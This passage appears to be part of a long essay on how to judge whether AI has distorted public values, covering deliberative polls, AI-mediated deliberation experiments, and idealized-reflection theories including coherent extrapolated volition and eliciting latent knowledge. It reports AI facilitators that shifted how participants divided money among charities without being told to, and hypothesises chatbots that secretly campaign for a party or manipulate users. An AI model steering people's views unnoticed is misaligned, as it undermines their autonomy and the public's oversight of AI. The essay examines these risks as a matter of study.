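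Some slow changes in values may happen because people gradually accept better arguments. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, base their forecasts on a theory that an opinion gains support over time if generally accepted kinds of argument justify it better than they justify its opposite. They report that the theory has accounted for past trends. If it is right, a steady change over several generations could be a sign of learning. But the theory predicts which opinions will become popular, not which are correct. If AI changed the kinds of argument people accept, the opinions best justified by the new kinds would gain support in the same way.

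### Which past should people restore?

Ecologists who agree that nature has declined still disagree about which earlier state to restore. In a conversation with Pauly published by Oceana (2017), the writer George Monbiot argues that British conservationists protect a landscape that sheep farming has stripped of most of its wildlife, because people have come to see that landscape as natural. Others value it for its history. UNESCO made England's Lake District a World Heritage Site in 2017, partly for its sheep-farming traditions.

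In North America, conservationists have often used 1492, the year Columbus arrived, as their baseline. In 2005, Josh Donlan and colleagues proposed using a baseline of about 13,000 years ago instead, before the continent lost most of its largest animals, and suggested bringing in elephants and cheetahs to replace extinct species. Better data on what lived there in 1492 would not settle this dispute, because the two sides want different things from the land.

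Anyone who wanted to restore earlier public values would similarly have to choose a year from decades of polls. The shifting baseline argument is a good reason to keep all the results, but not a reason to prefer any one year to the others or to today.

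## Can deliberation without AI validate public values?

Deliberation without AI can show whether citizens still endorse a value after hearing the case for and against it, but it cannot undo the influence AI had on them before the discussion. Under this proposal, a value counts as the public's own if a representative group of citizens would endorse it after an informed discussion in which no AI system takes part.

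This is a different kind of standard from a survey taken in 2022 or an estimate of a society without AI. Those baselines describe people whom chatbots had not influenced, so any value that chatbots spread counts as a departure from them. A deliberating panel may endorse such a value, and it may reject a prejudice far older than ChatGPT. If millions of people came to support the four-day week because a chatbot recommended it, and a panel still supports it after questioning employers and economists, the value passes regardless of its cause. That is why support among the citizens in the invented poll could end at 52%, higher than in the society without AI.

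### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the best-documented method, the deliberative poll. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe these steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample that matches the population on traits such as age and region.
2. The people in the sample answer a survey before they see any material.
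3. They receive a briefing with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. A committee whose members disagree with one another checks it for balance and accuracy.
4. Researchers randomly divide them into small groups. Moderators make sure each group covers both sides, and give no hint of their own views.
5. Each group agrees on questions, which its members put to experts with opposing views.
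6. Everyone answers the original survey again, in confidence.
7. A control group answers both surveys but gets no briefing and joins no discussion. Researchers compare its change in opinion with the participants' change.

Moderators never call a vote or press for agreement, so nobody has to reveal an unpopular view to the group. Citizens' assemblies, the other common format, usually meet over several weekends and try to agree on recommendations.

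The discussion seems to matter more than the briefing. Fishkin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who received information without discussing it changed their opinions little or not at all.

### What changed in Dallas, and what lasted

In September 2019, 526 registered American voters spent a long weekend at a Dallas hotel for a deliberative poll called America in One Room, and all but three completed it. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, then rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The control group had 844 people.

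Some opinions changed a great deal among those who deliberated, but hardly at all in the control group. The share of Republicans who wanted the country to accept fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while Democratic opposition to the idea rose from 58% to 75%. Republican support for protecting immigrants who had arrived illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%.

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed the same people for more than a year. They combined answers on the 26 proposals that had divided the parties most sharply into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative):

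| Subject | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| All five | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Participants moved left on four subjects and right on the economy, so the event did not simply push people towards one party's programme. But most of the movement had disappeared ten months later, and there seems to be no lasting effect on policy opinions when participants are compared with the control group.

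Participants did differ from the control group in how they intended to vote. Shortly before the 2020 election, they favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Participants were already somewhat more liberal and better educated at the start, which probably explains part of the gap. Fishkin and colleagues still found more support for Biden than people's original views and backgrounds predicted, mainly among those with middling scores. They attribute this extra support to a "civic awakening", since participants also followed the campaign more closely.

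This fading makes deliberation awkward to use as a baseline. A chatbot trained on the participants' views that Sunday would, by the following July, have been following opinions that many of them had given up. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a panel's purpose is to show what people think while the arguments are fresh, and that its members then went home to an exceptionally bitter campaign. That is a fair defence if one-sided messages wore away the new opinions. But participants may instead have reconsidered the weekend's arguments and found them weaker than they first seemed, in which case their July answers would be the better baseline. The surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations.

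### What "AI-free" would require

The Dallas organisers had no chatbots to keep out, because ChatGPT did not exist. Anyone repeating the event today would have to deal with AI at every step:

| Step | How AI could enter | What keeping it out would take |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | People with strong views on AI may be keener or less keen to attend an AI-free event | Matching the sample to the population on AI use as well as age and region |
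| First survey | Participants arrive with opinions that AI has influenced | Impossible; researchers can only record how much people use AI |
| Briefing | Writers search for evidence and draft with AI | Writers who work unaided, from sources whose authors also did |
| Small groups | Participants consult their phones; software moderates or takes notes | Human moderators and no devices |
| Questions to experts | Experts prepare their answers with AI | Unaided answers, though AI may have supplied some of what experts know |
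| Evenings and breaks | Participants ask a chatbot about the day's arguments | Collecting phones, or trusting a promise |
| Second survey | Researchers use AI to sort written comments | Fixed questions, with people reading any comments |
| Control group | Its members go on using AI | An extra control group that gives up AI for the same period |

The briefing would be the hardest part to keep free of AI. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) discloses that its authors used AI to find and summarise earlier research, polish their prose and help write their analysis code, but developed the ideas and the design themselves. This is only one case, but an organiser might invite these researchers to speak about assemblies, and a strict ban on AI would exclude them. A more workable rule would bar AI from drafting the briefing, have a person check every claim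 against its original source, and require experts to disclose how they prepared.

Organizers can keep participants away from AI in the evenings during a three-night hotel stay, but a citizens' assembly that meets over a series of weekends sends its members home for weeks at a time. Courts occasionally isolate juries, but few people with jobs or children would accept isolation for months, and those who did would not represent the public.

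The extra control group matters because participants in an AI-free event do two unusual things at once: they deliberate, and they stop using AI. If their opinions change, an ordinary control group cannot show which of the two was responsible. With four groups, researchers could find out:

| | Keeps using AI | Gives up AI |
|---|---|---|
| Does not deliberate | Ordinary control group | Shows the effect of a few days without AI |
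| Deliberates | Shows the effect of deliberation alone | The AI-free panel |

This design would also show whether banning AI changes the panel's conclusions. If both deliberating groups reached the same view, organisers could worry less about participants secretly using AI on their phones.

### The opinions people bring with them

Even a perfectly enforced ban would only keep AI out of the room. Its earlier effects would come in with the participants, and how far they affected the result would depend on how much the participants' starting opinions did. In a simple model, s is the weight of the starting view:

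final view = s × starting view + (1 − s) × the view that the arguments favour

Suppose s is 0.5 and the arguments alone would bring support for the four-day week to 49%. A panel drawn from today's public, where support is 55%, would end at 52%. A panel from the society without AI, where support is 48%, would end at 48.5%. AI originally raised support by 7 points, and 3.5 of those points would remain after deliberation without AI. Deliberation would remove the whole effect only if s were zero.

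In Dallas, participants' starting views still clearly affected where they ended up. On the proposal to accept fewer refugees, the Democrats who began at 0 ended at about 0.7, and the Republicans who began at 10 ended at about 6.5. More than half of the original gap remained after a weekend of balanced discussion. Some of the remaining gap reflects deep differences in the two groups' values, which a weekend is unlikely to remove.

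Participants also judge arguments by their current values, so a panel today might dismiss a warning about AI that a panel in 2019 would have taken seriously. Recruiting only people who have never used a chatbot would not solve this, because AI also influences non-users through the people around them.

A defender of this deliberation can accept all this, since the proposal never aimed to recover the values of people whom AI had not influenced. Outside influences shape everyone's values, and examining those values with others is one of the few ways people can make them their own. This reply is convincing within limits, but it means that a panel's endorsement of a value is not evidence that AI had little influence on it.

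### What would excluding AI cost?

The case for including AI in deliberation rests partly on *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), which tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people in Britain. The mediator is called the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. Participants, usually in groups of five, each wrote a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used those rankings as votes to choose a statement. Members then criticized the statement, and the system revised it.

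People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators by 56% to 44%. These mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, not professionals. Groups that used the machine also became less divided, as the gap between the majority's and minority's shares grew by about eight percentage points on average. The gap did not change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions.

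Tessler and colleagues also found that opinions converged in a similar way in rounds where a human mediator's statement won. This result is less prominent but more relevant to what would be lost by excluding AI. The benefit may come from having someone draft a fair compromise, which people can also do, although the human mediators took several minutes and the machine took seconds.

A deliberative poll does not ask participants for a compromise, so speed at drafting one is also of little use there. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that building a system to maximise consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it. Using the confidential survey to validate values avoids this dispute.

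More recent experiments give stronger reasons for caution about using AI in deliberation. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three divide real money among charities after five-minute online chats. In their main comparison, 675 people held discussions with no facilitator and with two kinds of AI facilitator. The AI did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high, and it did not make participation more equal. Most participants still preferred it, often because they felt it included everyone.

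The AI facilitators also changed where the money went. One charity, the Global Fund for Women, received 5.5 percentage points less with one facilitator and 3.8 points less with the other, though nobody had told the AI to disfavour it. Transcripts suggest that the facilitators repeated unusual proposals in their summaries, making them seem like serious starting points. The analysis of individual charities was exploratory. The experiment also had no human facilitators, so it cannot rule out that a person who summed up in the same way would have had the same effect. Still, an AI-free rule exists to prevent this kind of influence, and the participants' satisfaction did not reveal it.

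Some software moderates a deliberation without writing or summarising anything. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes a deliberative poll on climate and energy in 2021, in which 962 Americans met by video in 104 groups. An automated moderator ran a speaking queue with 45-second turns, encouraged quiet members to speak and stepped in when someone was abusive. The groups decided when they had covered a proposal. Opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, and participants rated the platform at least as highly as people had rated human moderators in other projects. The poll is good evidence that automated moderation works, but weak evidence that it works as well as human moderation, because nobody randomly assigned groups to one or the other.

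Under a strict definition, even that queue means the event is not AI-free. I would exclude only systems that produce claims, questions or summaries about the subject under discussion, because software that just counts seconds has much less opportunity to favour one side.

AI summaries deserve particular suspicion because they can obscure minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions and found that their summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, and a summary includes them only under a general heading. The problem may depend on how the AI system is designed. In the Habermas Machine's first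 drafts, minority opinions had a weight of 29%, equal to the minority's average share of the group, and this rose to 36% after criticism.

Without AI, organisers would certainly lose scale. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note that citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, and argue that AI could sort thousands of contributions and moderate discussions at little extra cost per person. They would keep AI separate from formal decisions. Even with AI, people's time is limited, and *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. In *5 dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation*, McKinney and Chwalisz (2025) add that technology needs stronger civic institutions around it.

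Testing whether the public would endorse a value does not require millions of participants, so losing scale matters less here than in a public consultation. The number of questions is a tighter limit. The Dallas weekend covered 47 proposals, so a developer with a thousand questions about how a chatbot should behave would need about 20 such weekends, or would have to choose the most important questions.

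Excluding AI might help with recruitment. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) described deliberation tasks to 1,850 Germans, randomly varying whether the description said a human or an AI would perform them. People who were told AI would do the work were less willing to take part and expected lower quality. However, they were judging a description, while the people who preferred AI facilitators in the charity experiment had just used them.

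### Who chooses the question?

Even without AI, whoever writes the briefing and the list of proposals can influence the result. A panel choosing between a four-day week and the present system may back the four-day week, but it may prefer longer holidays if those are also on the list.

Organisers have good safeguards against crude bias. In Dallas, most topics came from an earlier survey of what the public wanted candidates to discuss, and experts with opposing views checked the materials. Over 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. But participants are unlikely to notice an argument or option that everyone left out. This risk is greatest when an AI company pays for a panel on how its own chatbot should behave.

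Organisers could test for framing by giving randomly chosen groups different briefings, each written by a different side and checked for accuracy. If the groups reached similar conclusions, the framing probably did not decide the result. If they did not, the organisers would have to report that the public's considered view depended on the framing.

### How firm is a panel's verdict?

A panel of 523 people has a margin of error of about 4.3 points either way, even if the sample is perfectly random and its members do not affect one another. They do affect one another, since that is the point of discussion. If r measures how alike the members of a group become, from 0 to 1, the sample is worth only this many independent people:

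effective size = number of people / (1 + (group size − 1) × r)

With groups of 13 and an r of 0.1, the 523 participants count as about 238 independent ones, and the margin grows to 6.4 points. A result of 52% would then be very weak evidence that a majority of the public would support the four-day week after deliberating. Comparing the same people before and after is more precise, so a panel can detect a change in opinion more reliably than it can identify the majority view when opinion is closely divided.

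Panels may therefore disagree by chance alone. Suppose 52% of the whole public would support the policy after deliberation. Two independent panels of 500 people each would have opposing majorities about 30% of the time, even if discussion did not make each panel's members more alike. Differences in moderators, experts and the week's news would make disagreement more likely.

There is little evidence on how often real panels agree. The closest comes from the 2024 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, which also included a virtual assembly of 200 people who matched the British population. Many small groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion across the groups moved at least somewhat in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Views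 on Brexit did not change. All the groups used the same AI mediator and heard no experts, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether separate AI-free panels would agree. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that the slant of the mediator's statements predicted the changes in opinion.

A developer should run several panels and set the standard for passing in advance. If a value wins 70% in each of five panels, that is strong evidence that the public endorses it. If its support ranges from 46% to 55% across the panels, the developer should treat it as undecided and not present it as what the public really thinks.

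### A panel's authority over the public

Suppose the panels do agree, and 44% of their members support the four-day week, compared with 55% of the public. The philosopher Cristina Lafont has asked what such a result means for everyone who did not take part. The more deliberation changes the panelists' opinions, the less the panelists resemble the public they are supposed to represent. The public has not heard the arguments that persuaded the panelists and did not elect them to decide on its behalf.

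*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* offers three replies. One is that the panel shows what everyone would think under good conditions, and that everyone had a chance of being selected. This explains why the result is informative, but a person can accept that they would change their mind after a weekend of deliberation in Dallas and still object to someone acting on that prediction today. Appeals to what ideal reasoners would conclude have the same weakness, although here some real people have done the reasoning.

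Another reply is that newspapers and broadcasters can report the panel's reasons for others to judge. That respects people's right to decide, but hearing about other people's deliberation probably changes fewer minds than taking part.

The most ambitious reply is to let the whole public deliberate. In 2004, Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a Deliberation Day, when citizens across the United States would meet in small groups before a national election. This would answer Lafont best, but it would also be the hardest to do without AI. In groups of 13, a country with 50 million adults would need almost four million groups, each with a moderator. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* proposes automated moderation for this reason. Without AI, organisers may have to settle for a small panel whose authority the rest of the public can dispute.

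The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises small deliberating bodies more broadly, for appealing to the implausible idea of a democracy without power or politics. Parties and unions distort opinion, but they also organise people around shared interests and force governments to respond, which a random sample that disbands after a weekend cannot do.

A public vote can give a panel's conclusions the authority they lack. A citizens' assembly in British Columbia, Canada, spent most of 2004 studying electoral systems, and its members voted 146 to 7 for a new one. In a referendum in May 2005, 57.7% of voters agreed, just short of the 60% the government had required. When the province voted on the system again in 2009, only 39% supported it. Most voters had not studied the subject as the assembly had, so the votes don't show how many people rejected the assembly's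 reasons and how many never heard them.

A panel and a public can also agree. In 2017, 64% of an Irish citizens' assembly voted to make abortion lawful without restriction as to reasons, and a year later 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban, though the questions differed.

If AI helped to form public opinion, though, a referendum brings its influence back in, because voters, unlike the panel, have not spent a weekend deliberating without AI. A developer whose panel and public disagree therefore cannot get both independence from AI and democratic authority from a single result. It could publish the panel's reasons, give people time to discuss them and then survey the public again. If support fell from 55% towards the panel's 44%, the panel would have shown that many people held their view without having heard the objections. If support stayed at 55% among people who knew the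 panel's reasons, the developer would have little justification for overruling the public.

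## Can idealized reflection supply the standard, and may AI assist it?

Idealized reflection can expose mistakes in what people value. But it probably cannot supply a single standard for a whole public, because people who reflect in different ways may end up with different values. AI can help with parts of this reflection, as long as people can tell how its help changes the result.

Idealized reflection is a hypothetical process in which people work out what they value, using better information and reasoning than they have now. A deliberative panel is a modest version that real people can complete in a weekend. In the ideal version, people would have all the relevant facts and as much time as they needed. Supporters think people's true values are the ones they would hold at the end of this process, and that their current opinions are only a rough guide to those values.

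This standard doesn't depend on a date or on a world without chatbots. Suppose full reflection would bring support for the four-day week to 49%. Then today's 55% is six points too high, whatever caused the excess, and the 48% in the society without AI is one point too low.

### From ideal observers to extrapolated volition

In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth explained moral claims in terms of an ideal observer. Roughly, an act is right if this observer would approve of it. The observer knows all the non-moral facts, can picture them vividly, has no personal stake in the matter and no feelings about the particular people involved, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being.

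Full-information theories idealize the person whose good is in question, so they don't need an impartial judge. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, the philosopher David Sobel (2009) gives the example of someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if they tried it. Eating it would benefit them, so their present desires are a poor guide to what is good for them.

In Peter Railton's 1986 version, a person's good is what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully informed and rational. Railton's example is Lonnie, an ill traveller who craves milk and does not realise that he is dehydrated. If Lonnie understood his condition, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids. The wording matters because the informed and actual selves have different needs. For example, someone who knows a city perfectly does not need a map, but would want their lost self to have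 one.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) extended the idea to all of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposed that a very powerful AI should predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. He illustrated some of these conditions with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a better-informed Fred would ask for B. Fred also plans to kill a man he hates, though he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI would not count the killing as something Fred wants.

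The AI would act only where people's predicted wishes agreed, and it would weigh how strong and settled those wishes were as well as how many people held them. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a mild, confused one held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand, that would be a reason to stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecake, but not to make people eat it. Yudkowsky was revising these rules while writing the essay, so they are best read as a sketch.

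| Theory | Whose judgment counts | What is idealized |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer (Firth) | An impartial judge | Knowledge, imagination, impartiality, calm, consistency |
| Full information (Railton) | A better-informed version of the person | Information and reasoning |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (Yudkowsky) | Humanity, as an AI predicts it would become | Knowledge, thinking, character, shared development |

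Firth's observer has no particular history, so chatbots cannot have influenced it. The other two theories start from actual people. If years of conversation with a chatbot have changed the kind of person Fred wishes to be, an AI that extrapolates from that wish will carry the chatbot's influence forward.

### Can one judge compare every life?

Fully informed people choosing between lives or societies would have to know what each is like. In 1994, Sobel argued that no single judge could know this. *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern Branwen's summary of that paper, describes two kinds of judge. A "serial" judge lives through every possible life in turn and remembers them all, but those memories prevent it from experiencing a new life as someone who has known no other would. An "amnesia" judge forgets each life before starting another, so it can experience each one properly, but its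 verdicts at different times may conflict.

Connie Rosati raised a related problem in 1995. Norlin (1995) explains it in *Review of Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*: a person has to be sensitive to appreciate a life of close attention to others, and insensitive to appreciate a life of cheerful obtuseness. A judge who could fully appreciate both would have no stable character on which to base a preference. A public choosing between a society that relies on AI advice and one that does without it would have the same difficulty, since each may look better to people whose habits already suit it.

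Branwen replies that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never makes mistakes, which is too much to expect in any moral theory. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis Branwen summarises, suggests comparing lives two at a time and accepting a ranking that is accurate but imprecise, much as people rank flavours of ice cream. Norlin points out that Rosati shows only that such a judge is hard to imagine, and adds that a theory could require people to know as much as they can, not everything.

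These replies make the standard more realistic but less neutral. If people can take in only some of the facts, someone has to choose which ones, and that choice may affect what they conclude.

### Reflection with more than one ending

Even people who learn all the same facts may reach different conclusions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that the order in which people learn facts, read books and have experiences could permanently affect what they value.

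In an invented example, Ana rates the four-day week from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). She starts at 50, and each argument she hears moves her rating halfway towards its conclusion.

| Order of arguments | Start | After one argument | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 50 | 75 | 37.5 |
| Against, then for | 50 | 25 | 62.5 |

Ana has the same information in both cases but ends up on opposite sides. Hearing the arguments again does not settle her view, which then swings between about 33 and 67. If she gave every argument equal weight, however recently she had heard it, she would end at 50 in either order. A designer could remove the effect of order by changing how she reasons, but the designer's choice of method would then help determine her answer.

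Carlsmith doubts that there is a neutral way to choose a method of reflection. People's present ideas about how to reflect may conflict or be mistaken. Whether they would approve of the method afterwards is too easy a test, because a person could be brainwashed into believing that the brainwashing had enlightened them. He imagines a novel that contains no false statements but turns altruistic readers into egoists. An altruist might see the novel as corrupting, while the egoist she would become would call it an education. Carroll and colleagues' two versions of Bob disagree in the same way.

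One reply is that all reasonable forms of reflection may eventually converge. Carlsmith accepts that they might, but no one has shown that they do. In 2025, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argued that people should not expect most of society to converge on the right moral view. They also considered whether bargaining between people with different views could still lead to a good future.

A better reply is to accept that reflection can lead to several outcomes and look for what they share. Suppose researchers could run ten reasonable forms of reflection, and final support for the four-day week ranged from 35% to 65%, while support for chatbots that secretly campaign for a party never passed 5%. A developer would learn almost nothing about whether to favor the four-day week but would have a strong reason not to build such chatbots. Idealized reflection is therefore more useful for ruling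 values out than for choosing a complete set of values for AI systems to follow.

### Why should an idealized self bind the actual one?

The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that people's desires make things good should prefer idealized desires to actual ones. As Sobel recounts the argument, repairing a watch makes sense only because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If people's desires determine what is good for them, there seems to be nothing that idealized desires could reflect more accurately than actual ones.

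Sobel replies that the point of idealizing is to let people respond to what an option is really like. Someone comparing ice creams should taste them without toothpaste in their mouth, even though the best flavour for them depends entirely on their reaction. This is a convincing reason to correct ignorance, but it gives less support to Yudkowsky's proposal to predict how people's characters would change, since a new character could change which ice cream someone likes.

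Rosati's other objection is that an idealized adviser may care about things the actual person does not. For example, the adviser needs empathy to understand how the person's bluntness hurts their friends, but if the person lacks empathy, the advice may not move them. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order it just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would. The intuition behind such cases, according to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, is that the goals by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to their own.

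Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati by treating people's ideals as part of their motivation. A blunt person who wishes to be kinder would then have a reason of their own to listen to a kinder adviser. But this reply does not help with someone who has no such wish.

The problem gets worse as the adviser knows more. Carlsmith points out that a version of him with full information might need a brain the size of a galaxy. That version might prefer a universe full of incomprehensible machinery to one full of happy puppies, and he could not tell whether it had discovered something or gone wrong. He concludes that people can consult their idealized selves but still have to decide how far to follow them.

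Yudkowsky accepted a similar limit for human politics. If Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, a politician should not claim to be carrying out Fred's true wishes. For an AI, Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", a person who would review the predicted outcome and could stop the AI. But a judge chosen from Americans of 1800 might have rejected the America of 2000, since even most abolitionists of the time would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A Last Judge could therefore prevent a disaster or block moral progress, and might not be able to tell the difference.

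### The circularity argument

No one can carry out fully idealized reflection, so AI might help in several ways. It could simulate how people would reflect, supply facts and arguments to people who are reflecting, or advise them on what to conclude. Critics can object that this makes the standard circular:

1. AI may have influenced what people value, so they need a standard by which to judge that influence.
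2. The proposed standard is what people would value after idealized reflection.
3. They cannot find out what that is without AI assistance.
4. AI assistance affects the result.
5. People cannot judge AI's influence by a result that AI has affected.
6. So they cannot judge AI's influence by AI-assisted reflection.

Step 1 is true, but we need a comparison independent of AI only when measuring AI's influence. Idealized reflection is meant to judge whether people have good reasons for their new values, and a chatbot may have supplied those reasons.

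Step 2 concerns what people would conclude, not what an AI predicts they would conclude. If full reflection would lead to 49% support and an AI predicts 55%, the prediction is wrong and the standard is unchanged. In practice, however, nobody can run the full reflection to check the prediction. When an AI advises people who are actually reflecting, it can change their reflection as well as the report of it.

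Step 3 is too strong. People have reflected on their values for thousands of years without AI, and panels can still do so. Unaided reflection falls well short of the ideal, but people can use it to check AI-assisted reflection on questions simple enough for both.

Step 4 is usually true, though the effect may be small or harmless. A program that correctly adds up the costs of a policy affects the result, but few people would object to it. Assistance can also matter more than it seems to, since an AI could move Ana by 25 points just by choosing the order of two accurate arguments.

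Step 5 is the weakest. A faulty check can still detect an error, provided that the check does not share it. Suppose AI caused the whole of the six-point difference between today's 55% and the 49% that full reflection would produce. AI assistance then pushes the reflection too:

gap found = AI's push on today's opinion − AI's push on the reflection

| AI's push on the reflection | Result of reflection | Gap found (true gap: 6 points) |
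|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 6 points |
| 1 point up | 50% | 5 points |
| 6 points up | 55% | 0 points |
| 3 points down | 46% | 9 points |

AI-assisted reflection completely misses an earlier AI influence on the public's values only when the assistance pushes those values in the same way. That is most likely when the same AI system, or a closely related one, influenced the public and then assisted the reflection. The circularity argument is therefore a good reason not to let a system certify its own influence, but it does not rule out all AI assistance.

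A critic can answer that nobody knows how much AI influences the reflection. To measure that influence, researchers would need to know the result of unassisted ideal reflection, which is what they were trying to find out. They can only reduce the problem by keeping AI away from the reflection, or by comparing kinds of assistance that are unlikely to share faults.

### Shielding human deliberation

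In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed "decoupling" deliberation from competition. AI systems would earn money, provide security and compete for influence on people's behalf, while people worked out at their own pace what they wanted. The values that prevailed would then depend on what people concluded rather than on which values were easiest to give an AI or most useful for winning.

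Christiano admits that persuasion complicates this plan. People have to talk to learn from one another, but every conversation is also a chance to manipulate someone. He suggests that groups could deliberate separately for a long time, or agree early on to ban some kinds of manipulation. He expects either approach to be messy, and groups that separate may find it hard to trust each other when they meet again.

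Another objection is that competition may help keep people's thinking sound. Christiano accepts that a shielded community with bad habits of reasoning could keep them indefinitely. In an online exchange about the proposal, Wei Dai went further and suggested that good habits of reasoning spread largely because societies without them lost out. Dai guessed that humanity could lose more than half of the future's potential value by deliberating badly. Christiano guessed that it could lose about 10% from failures that wise people could avoid and another 10% from harder ones. Neither figure rests on data, but if Dai is closer to the truth, protecting people from AI persuasion would leave most of the danger.

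Someone or something also has to decide which messages the shield blocks. If software decides, its designers have to tell it how manipulation differs from argument, and a mistake could bias everything that follows. The shield also wouldn't remove the influence that AI had already had.

### A chain of future selves

In 2012, Christiano proposed defining an AI's goal by what a person would conclude after reflecting for a very long time in an isolated simulation. He later worried that an AI might be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, and that the imagined people would be very unlike real ones. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), which he wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a more gradual approach. The approach assumes that researchers have solved the report's main problem, which is how to make an AI answer clear questions honestly.

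The process works roughly like this:

1. The AI considers many possible futures, and a person asks it what would happen to them over the next day in each.
2. The person picks the future self, or someone else, whom they would most trust to make the next decision.
3. The AI predicts whom that person would pick in turn, and repeats this many times.
4. The AI chooses the action that the last person in the chain would like best.

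Nobody in the chain has to judge the distant future before learning enough to judge it. Today's person only has to check, for example, that tomorrow's self is safe and has eaten. Meanwhile, the AI protects people and keeps their options open.

Small mistakes could accumulate. If each choice in a chain of 100 had an independent 1% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one would be 63%. The report replies that people already live this way, since what they do today shapes who makes their decisions tomorrow. That is a fair point, but in ordinary life no powerful AI acts on a prediction of where the whole chain will lead.

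The proposal includes a test for manipulation that people cannot recognise. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips made shows someone a ten-second advert, and five years later that person devotes their life to making them. They could examine their reasoning and find nothing wrong. But they could instead have seen any of thousands of other adverts that would have seemed just as acceptable beforehand, and after almost any of them, they would have had no interest in paperclips. The unusual result is therefore suspect, even if nobody knows how the advert worked.

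Researchers could apply the same idea to chatbots by comparing people's values today with the values they would hold after using many slightly different chatbots. If support for the four-day week were 55% with the actual chatbot but about 48% with nearly all the others, researchers would have reason to investigate. But they would miss any influence that all the chatbots shared.

An unusual result can also be the right one. *Eliciting latent knowledge* imagines that people slowly lose their reason in most atmospheres and stay sane only in the one they evolved to breathe. If an AI trusted the most common result, it would treat madness as the correct conclusion. The report therefore suggests favouring the average unless there is a good argument against it, for example that one situation is much closer to the conditions people are adapted to. Someone still has to judge which arguments are good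 enough. The method also relies on the AI to predict what would have happened in each alternative, including how other people and AI systems would have acted, and the report accepts that this problem may remain unsolved.

### Several AIs, and work that people can check

Using several independently built AI systems makes it less likely that one system's bias will decide the result. Researchers could randomly assign similar panels to different AI advisers and give another panel only human advisers. If the panels ended at 40%, 49% and 58%, the choice of adviser would clearly matter. Results all near 49% would be encouraging, especially if the panel without AI agreed.

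The protection depends on how independent the AI systems are, as it does with newspapers and other influences on opinion, and companies may train their systems in similar ways. The panel without AI could reveal a bias that the systems share, but only on questions that people can handle without AI.

Another option is to limit AI to tasks whose results people can check, such as finding a source, adding up costs or pointing out a contradiction. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a man thinks it wrong to let a child drown to avoid ruining an expensive suit, but acceptable to buy the suit when the money could save a distant child. He also believes there is no moral difference between the two cases. An AI could point out that these beliefs conflict, and he could check this himself. He would still have to decide which belief to give up, and no calculation could check that decision.

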